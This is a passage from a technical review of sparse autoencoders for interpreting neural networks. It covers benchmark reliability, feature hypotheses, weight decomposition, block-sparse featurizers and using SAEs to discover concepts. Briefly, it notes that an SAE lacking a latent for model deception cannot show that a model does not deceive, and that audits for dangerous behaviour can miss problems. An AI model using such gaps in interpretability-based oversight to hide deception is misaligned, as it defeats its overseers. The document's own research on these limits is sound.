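| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |

The TPP scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole average score before the difference meant anything. The metric also failed the other two checks. In every SAE Chanin followed through training, the TPP score fell as training went on when the benchmark removed 50 or more latents, so the metric rated SAEs lower the more they were trained. On synthetic data with known features, TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin advises against using TPP. These experiments used Gemma 2 2B and synthetic data, not the GPT-2 dictionaries, so they do not disprove the decline with size, but they do mean that the decline is not a good reason to choose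 one dictionary over another.

The probing evidence is more reliable. In the synthetic test, single-latent probing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the directions, on tasks about features the SAE had room to learn. But probing is still a poor way to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each, and a different SAE scored best for each seed on the five-dataset version of single-latent probing. Large differences between dictionary sizes on a given dataset are therefore probably real, but small ones may be noise. A researcher who follows the advice to choose by task needs many test examples and preferably several training runs.

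The audit also weakens one result in favour of nested dictionaries. The evidence that they are better at removing the association between profession and gender comes from the kind of test SAEBench calls Spurious Correlation Removal. On synthetic data, that metric ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, so the absorption results are unaffected.

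### Several levels of description

Bart and colleagues compare latents and meta-latents to the levels that scientists use for natural systems, such as cells and organisms, or atoms and molecules. No level is right for every purpose. On this view, asking for a single list of units is a mistake, and a unit is simple or complex only relative to a level. Nested dictionaries apply this idea by providing broad and narrow latents in one SAE.

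The comparison with biology goes further than the evidence supports. Biologists can often explain what an organism does by what its cells do, but researchers cannot yet move between latents and meta-latents without losing a lot of information, because meta-latents only partly reconstruct the latents' directions and leave out their encoder rules. The levels also depend on settings such as the number of meta-latents, and there is little evidence that GPT-2's computation is organised at either level.

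### Features as results of computation

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) raises a more basic objection. Lewis Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. Smith accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts the stronger claim that a network's whole computation consists of manipulating such directions and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

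One of Smith's counterexamples is a loop counter, a variable that records how many times a program has repeated a step. A program may need this variable even though it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, someone would struggle to interpret it from the texts that activate it most, because its meaning depends on the procedure that uses it.

Smith found a milder version of the problem in small Pythia models. Several SAE latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. However, the texts that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested more specific roles. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may differ between contexts.

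Smith then considers knowledge that a system has without storing it as a feature, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. A chess program could work out where a knight can go by looking up a stored rule, but it would need further machinery to use that rule. If every piece of machinery needed another stored rule, the process would never end, so at some point the system must behave correctly without consulting one. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, and the reasons for that preference may not be written down anywhere in the system. Smith suggests that circuits may come first, and that features may sometimes be a by-product of them.

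Stitching cannot detect this kind of incompleteness, because Smith's objection would apply even to a dictionary with no reconstruction error. For example, a latent for Arabic text might depend only on the alphabet, or on grammar too. The dictionary entry could look the same in both cases, although the network would recognise Arabic in very different ways.

The argument shows only what is possible, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Whatever an early layer passes to a later one through the residual stream must also appear in the activations, so an SAE could find the results of even a tacit rule there. The objection is strongest against safety guarantees. An SAE can provide an existence proof, such as a latent that activates when a model deceives someone. But a catalogue with no such latent would not show that the model cannot deceive,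 just as bacteria can pursue reproductive success without representing it internally.

### Units in the weights

If the rules are in the circuits, researchers could look for units in the weights, which determine what the network computes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists parameter decomposition, which splits trained weights into components, as one of four families of methods for recovering features. In the simplest form, each weight matrix is a sum of simpler matrices:

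$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} W_c$$

Components that add up exactly to $W$ are complete in one clear sense, because they leave no part of the weights out. Uniqueness is much harder. A matrix that passes two numbers through unchanged, for instance, can be split in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

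In the first version, each component handles one of the numbers. In the second, one component handles their average and the other handles half their difference. The weights alone give no reason to prefer either version.

The network's behaviour could help us choose between the two versions. Suppose that only one of the two numbers is ever nonzero at a time. The first version then needs only one component on each input, since removing the other wouldn't change the output, while the second version always needs both. If the two numbers were always equal or always opposite, the second version would need fewer components. A rule that favours using few components on each input therefore makes the choice less arbitrary, by basing it on what the network does with real data.

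The same rule could bring compound units back. If both numbers were usually nonzero, a single component equal to the whole matrix would replace two separate components. A decomposition method also needs a limit on how complicated each component can be, and the right limit is debatable in the same way as the right L0.

Working with weights doesn't automatically remove the choice of size either. With $C = 1$, the only component is the original matrix, while a method with a large $C$ could split one component into two identical halves. The choice of $C$ would stop mattering only if, as $C$ increased, the surplus components stayed at zero and the same nonzero components reappeared. Researchers could test this by repeating the decomposition with different values of $C$ and random seeds, much as stitching and seed comparisons test SAEs. To show that the components explain the computation, they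 would also have to remove or change them and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Subspaces and manifolds

Other researchers still look for basic units in the activations but do not assume that each unit is a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2024), from whom Leask and colleagues partly took the idea of irreducible units, argued that some language-model features are irreducible yet have more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if it separates into lower-dimensional features that vary independently or never occur together. The ring of weekdays needs two coordinates, but these are not independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The whole ring can therefore be a unit even though neither coordinate is.

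Bhalla and colleagues argue that such geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability. They think this would explain several disappointing results with SAEs. Two training runs could cover the same curve with different latents, so their latents would not match even though the network had only one curve. Steering with a single latent could also fail, because moving along a straight line takes the activation off the curve.

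A dictionary's existing latents can help find these objects. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B using a statistical measure of which latents tend to activate together or exclude each other. The groups included known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard this method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

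Their results on years show that a unit's boundaries can still be unclear. Some latents respond to the last digit, so they activate once every ten years, and others carry information about the decade. Together they trace one curve, but the decade and the last digit also look like meaningful parts, so the curve's shape alone doesn't justify calling it a single unit.

Block-sparse featurizers learn larger units from the start. In Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, the dictionary consists of blocks of $b$ directions each, and the reconstruction uses only a few blocks:

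$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g\,\mathbf{z}_g$$

Here $S$ is the set of active blocks, the $b$ columns of $D_g$ are the directions in block $g$, and $\mathbf{z}_g$ holds $b$ coordinates, which can be negative. In two of the three versions, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. The length of $\mathbf{z}_g$ represents how strongly a concept is present, and its direction represents the position within the concept. Rotating the axes inside a block changes the coordinates but not the reconstruction, so the unit is the subspace, and its axes are at best unique only up to such rotations.

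Fel and colleagues tested the method on curve detectors in the image model Inception v1. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, with gaps between the orientations. An SAE filled most of the gaps but still used a separate latent for each small range of angles. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with blocks of 16 dimensions, far more than a ring needs, and found one block that stayed active for curves of every orientation.

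To see how the block represents orientation, they showed the model artificial curves at angles $\theta$ from 0 to 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution, $\mathbf{m}(\theta)$. Because the contribution returns to its starting point after a full turn, they could write it as a sum of waves:

$$\mathbf{m}(\theta) = \mathbf{m}_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(\mathbf{u}_\omega \cos \omega\theta + \mathbf{v}_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

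The wave numbered $\omega$ goes round its own loop $\omega$ times during one full turn of the curve. The first three accounted for 89% of the variance:

| Wave | Share of variance | Repeats after a turn of |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega = 1$ | 59% | 360 degrees |
| $\omega = 2$ | 18% | 180 degrees |
| $\omega = 3$ | 12% | 120 degrees |

The second wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain an old observation that some families of curve neurons respond to curves 180 degrees apart. In their account, those neurons respond to the second wave. If so, the many separate detectors that earlier work described would be partial views of one object.

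The single block is good evidence that a larger unit can keep together what an SAE splits up. The waves are weaker evidence because any smooth closed curve can be described this way, usually with most of its variance in the first few waves, although Fel and colleagues report that the result is far from their random baseline. The explanation of the neurons also raises a problem for atomicity, because if some neurons use the second wave separately, the block may contain several units that the network can read independently.

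Researchers must still choose a block size. Fel and colleagues addressed this with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. For example, 16 active four-dimensional blocks and 64 active latents both use 64 coordinates, but identifying the blocks among 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while identifying the latents among 32,768 takes about 664. Larger blocks also need more coordinates, so the saving has a limit. For DINOv3, a large image model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. Description length is better than guessing a block size, but the best size fell as the number of blocks grew, so the two choices depend on each other.

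An independent test found further problems. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, generated data from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present in each example. They measured what share of a feature's variance its best-matching unit recovered:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
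| SAE, ungrouped latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

In a similar toy test, Fel and colleagues reported scores of 0.93 to 0.97 for blocks and 0.53 for an SAE. Blocks also score higher than the grouped SAE, but by a smaller margin. The grouped SAE is the more demanding comparison because a single direction cannot trace a curve.

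However, the blocks split features too, even when the dictionary had 128 blocks for the 128 features. A split feature usually occupied two blocks, which covered nearly perpendicular portions of the shape. Each feature had a block to itself in at least one of ten runs with different random seeds, but the harder shapes that split varied from run to run. Some three-dimensional blocks also merged up to three one-dimensional features. Using blocks of different sizes did not help, because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

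Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete for each input, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. But in real image models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks. So far, larger units have not produced a unique or atomic list. Fel and colleagues also suspect that blocks are a poor match for language, where features may be hierarchical or change over time. They present blocks as one example of fitting the unit to the data.

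### Finding concepts nobody had specified

A canonical list matters less if researchers use SAEs only to suggest ideas, which they then check by other means. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best suited to this use. Three of them later proposed the atomic theory, but their argument for using SAEs for discovery does not depend on it.

"Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts" distinguishes between the two uses in its title. Acting on a known concept, such as sycophancy, means detecting it or steering the model with it, and SAEs have done badly at both. In one study the paper cites, classifiers that used SAE latents did not outperform classifiers that used the original activations across 113 tasks. In another, prompting and finetuning both steered a model better than an SAE did. One reason is that an SAE's reconstruction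 loses some of the information in the activations. These results limit the advice to choose a dictionary by task, since the best choice for a known concept may be not to use an SAE.

In the second case, the researcher has a question but does not know which concept will answer it. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a method for finding out what makes people click on news headlines:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines.
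2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines that express surprise receive more clicks".

This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study used a close relative of SAEs to examine how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed it.

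Unreliable latents are acceptable for discovery because the researcher can check the concept directly. Suppose a "surprise" latent misses half of the surprising headlines. Once the latent has been described, a person or a language model can label every headline for surprise and test whether surprise is linked to clicks, without using the latent again. Duplicate and split latents waste some effort but do not make the final test wrong. Disagreement between training runs can even be useful, because each new SAE may suggest concepts that the others missed.

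Compound latents can still mislead. If a latent represents climate protests, its description may pass the test even though any protest attracts clicks and the climate adds nothing. The researcher would have to test the parts separately. Searching thousands of latents will also turn up some that predict clicks by chance, so the final test needs headlines that weren't used to select the latents.

Checking also cannot reveal a concept that no latent suggested. This may not matter to a social scientist who wants a few good hypotheses, but it is a serious limitation for someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour, who could find three problems and still miss a fourth.
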